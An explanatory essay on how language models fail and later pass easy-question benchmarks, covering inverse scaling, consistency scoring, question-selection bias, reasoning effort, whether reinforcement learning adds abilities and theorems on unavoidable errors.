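### Tests that models failed and later passed

Larger models do worse on some tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a 2022 contest to find such tasks, and Ian McKenzie and colleagues described eleven of them. In one, the model has to complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", presumably because they had memorized the proverb better.

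Jason Wei and colleagues then repeated the tests with models of up to 540 billion parameters. Accuracy still declined steadily on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest ones. Wei and colleagues suggested that a medium-sized model can pick up the distracting pattern, while a larger one can also work out that it should ignore it. If so, extrapolating from small models can wrongly predict that larger ones will do worse.

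Commonsense tests have a similar history. In HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues an everyday description. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that models of the time had trouble telling from the real ending. People scored over 95 per cent and the best models under 48. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent. GPT-4 was still pretrained on next-token prediction, so that objective had not made the earlier failures permanent. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the test questions in training.

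### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google built a harder test of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

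The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often each model would get all four questions in a family right on each of four tries. The five averaged 86 per cent, from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The score is bound to be lower when one mistake in 16 answers counts as failure. With 97.8 per cent accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored only 70 per cent if its errors had been random. It scored much higher because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Weaker models were more erratic. Given four tries at a question, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right at least once 84 per cent of the time on average, but right all four times only 53 per cent of the time.

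Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the leading ones answered at least one question correctly in almost every family. This is weak evidence, since one correct answer in 16 attempts is enough and a model can sometimes guess the answer when it is a small number of mugs. The four questions in a family also weren't always equally hard. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

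About 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, although only 58 per cent of the questions include one. The most common misreadings were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Another 8 per cent of wrong answers came from treating an altered question, such as a well-known riddle with a changed detail, as the familiar version. These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the causes, though a second model assigned the same cause in 84 per cent of cases.

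*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) also found a large weakness in vision. On tasks such as counting tangled loops, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent, the highest of six models, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Newer models may do better. Neither test links the visual errors to next-token prediction, because neither varies how the models were trained.

### What the selection of questions does to the scores

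Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of five, later seven, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

Selecting questions that panel models failed also makes those models look worse. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10 per cent of easy questions, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first will score zero and the second 90 per cent. The real filter was much milder because it kept a question if any panel model failed it, but it still distorts comparisons between old and new models. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, was right 84.5 per cent of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8 per cent of the time. Some of that difference comes from how the questions were chosen.

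Comparing models that were not on the panel avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 met the strict consistency standard in 49.7 per cent of families and Fable 5.2 in 73.7 per cent. GPT-6 Astra met it in 83.4 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92.4 per cent. These are large gains between closely related models, though the companies haven't isolated what produced them.

Bigger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company. One exception was Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-range model that beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. Size helped most clearly with carrying out simple procedures on text, where the smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors. In 42 of the 132 errors, the model worked out the right answer and then wrote down a different one.

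The researchers also filtered the questions by human performance, keeping a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question. On those questions, individuals working with pen and paper were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models were on the full set. The researchers did not ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so no human figure is comparable to the 86 per cent.

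### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models let users set how much they reason, which comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning. The table shows how often Gemini 3.6 Flash answered a whole family consistently at three reasoning settings.

| Kind of question | No reasoning | About 1,000 tokens | About 3,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and procedures | 2% | 57% | 70% |
| Reasoning and language | 6% | 29% | 49% |
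| Space and position | 5% | 24% | 35% |
| Vision | 15% | 31% | 29% |

A little reasoning helped on every type of task, but more of it helped only on tasks that didn't involve vision. Across all 18 models, going from low to high effort raised the score for following awkward instructions by 28.5 points and the score for counting objects by 1.9. A chain of thought lets a model check each step of a procedure, but a model that has misread the picture will reason from the wrong facts.

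The categories closest to contextual judgement gained moderately. Commonsense questions improved by 13.8 points and questions about implied meaning by 10.7, but the two categories together had only seven families of questions, too few for a firm conclusion. In other tests, reasoning reduced o1's bias towards likely answers but did not remove it, and GPT-5.5 passed a version of the car wash question only with thinking on.

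Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on vision questions fell from 62 to 48 per cent when reasoning effort rose from low to very high, although the test covered only 51 families of questions, so chance could explain part of the drop. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Irrelevant details increasingly distracted Claude models, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the details but became too quick to apply the solution to a familiar problem. Both are failures to judge what matters in a problem.

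### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or makes it reliably do what it could already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

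| Model | Success rate on problem A | On problem B | Average on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 5% | 5% | Both |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | Only A |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

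Reinforcement learning can improve a model by changing very few of its token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 10 to 19.3 per cent after training. They let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", with no other change, recovered 35 per cent.

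So the original model could already write nearly all of a good solution. It lacked only a few choices about where to go next, but those choices changed everything that followed. Adding words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. Knowing when to change direction could count as a new ability or as better use of an old one, depending partly on how we define a new ability.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or either way at random, then trained them on harder puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent accuracy because they learned which method suited which puzzle. Models that knew only one levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent and never developed the other.

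Most evidence for new abilities comes from models combining skills they already have. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three functions raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 4.8 to 42.6 per cent, while practice on single functions raised it only to 14.8 per cent. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a small model trained on two-part problems solved 69 per cent of three-part problems, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models also applied what they learned in a number game to larger puzzles and to solutions with unfamiliar structures.

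The newest study found no such effect. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked models to write programs in a small language that they could not use before the experiment. Models that had seen only one-step programs never learned to write two-step ones through reinforcement learning. Once models had seen 100 suitable two-step examples, reinforcement learning helped slightly with 64 attempts per problem, but not with 512. Adding more examples helped far more. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that needed a new strategy.

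A likely reason for the conflicting results is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that models produce no such successes on the problems most in need of new methods. If a model succeeds once in 20 tries, a batch of 64 attempts will almost certainly contain a success. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is 0.6 per cent. Training on easier problems first may bring harder ones within reach, which would let reinforcement learning extend abilities gradually.

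To improve at contextual judgement, models may mostly need to become more reliable. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 15 of the 53 models gave the right answer, "drive", on some of their ten tries but not all. However, getting it right at least once in many tries is weak evidence of ability when there are only two options, since tossing a coin would give "drive" at least once in four tries 94 per cent of the time.

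### Can some limits never be scaled away?

Mohsin and colleagues argue that every language model must make some errors, whatever its size. They offer several proofs, and what these mean in practice depends on their assumptions.

Their opening theorem starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. This assumes that the correct answers can be chosen to contradict the models, but real facts, such as where a car is, don't depend on what a chatbot answers. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but not that any model must be wrong about the actual world.

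A related theorem extends the argument to show that every model makes infinitely many errors. The printed proof has a slip, because its formula uses each model only once, but a sequence that includes every model infinitely often would fix it.

Another theorem uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would turn it into a perfect solver, so it must make infinitely many. The proof assumes that the model must output yes or no every time. A model that can also output "I don't know" can avoid false answers. Even an infinite set of failures may also be rare among the questions people ask.

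The remaining results concern memory. A finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and Mohsin and colleagues argue that it needs more training examples as the number of facts grows. They assume each fact is like a separate coin toss, so knowing one never helps with another. Their exact formula is doubtful because, in the proof, they treat a sufficient number of examples as the number required. But the general point holds for arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' work, though a model can still look those up.

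The theorems about truth and halting cover any computable predictor, so they don't show that next-token prediction in particular causes errors. None of the proofs applies to the car wash question, because its answer is neither arbitrary nor impossible to compute. Corielli's sufficiency gap is a more relevant limit for practical advice.

### When a famous failure disappears

A model may pass a famous test like the car wash question because its training data included the answer, whether by chance or because developers added it. Other questions can reveal what the model has learned:

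| What the model has learned | Famous question | New question with a hidden constraint | Similar question without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published answer | Right | Wrong | Right |
| To assume there is always a catch | Right | Right | Wrong |
| To check what the goal requires | Right | Right | Right |

Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which makes it harder for models to memorise the answers. But their test has no equivalent of the last column, because the variations in each family keep the same underlying task instead of removing a constraint.

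General progress did not reliably predict selectivity on Li and colleagues' paired questions. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, was clearly more selective than GPT-5.4, from March 2026, although R1 scores about 140 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.4 scores 156. The two models differ in size, data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which of these would have helped GPT-5.4 notice that the car was needed at the destination.
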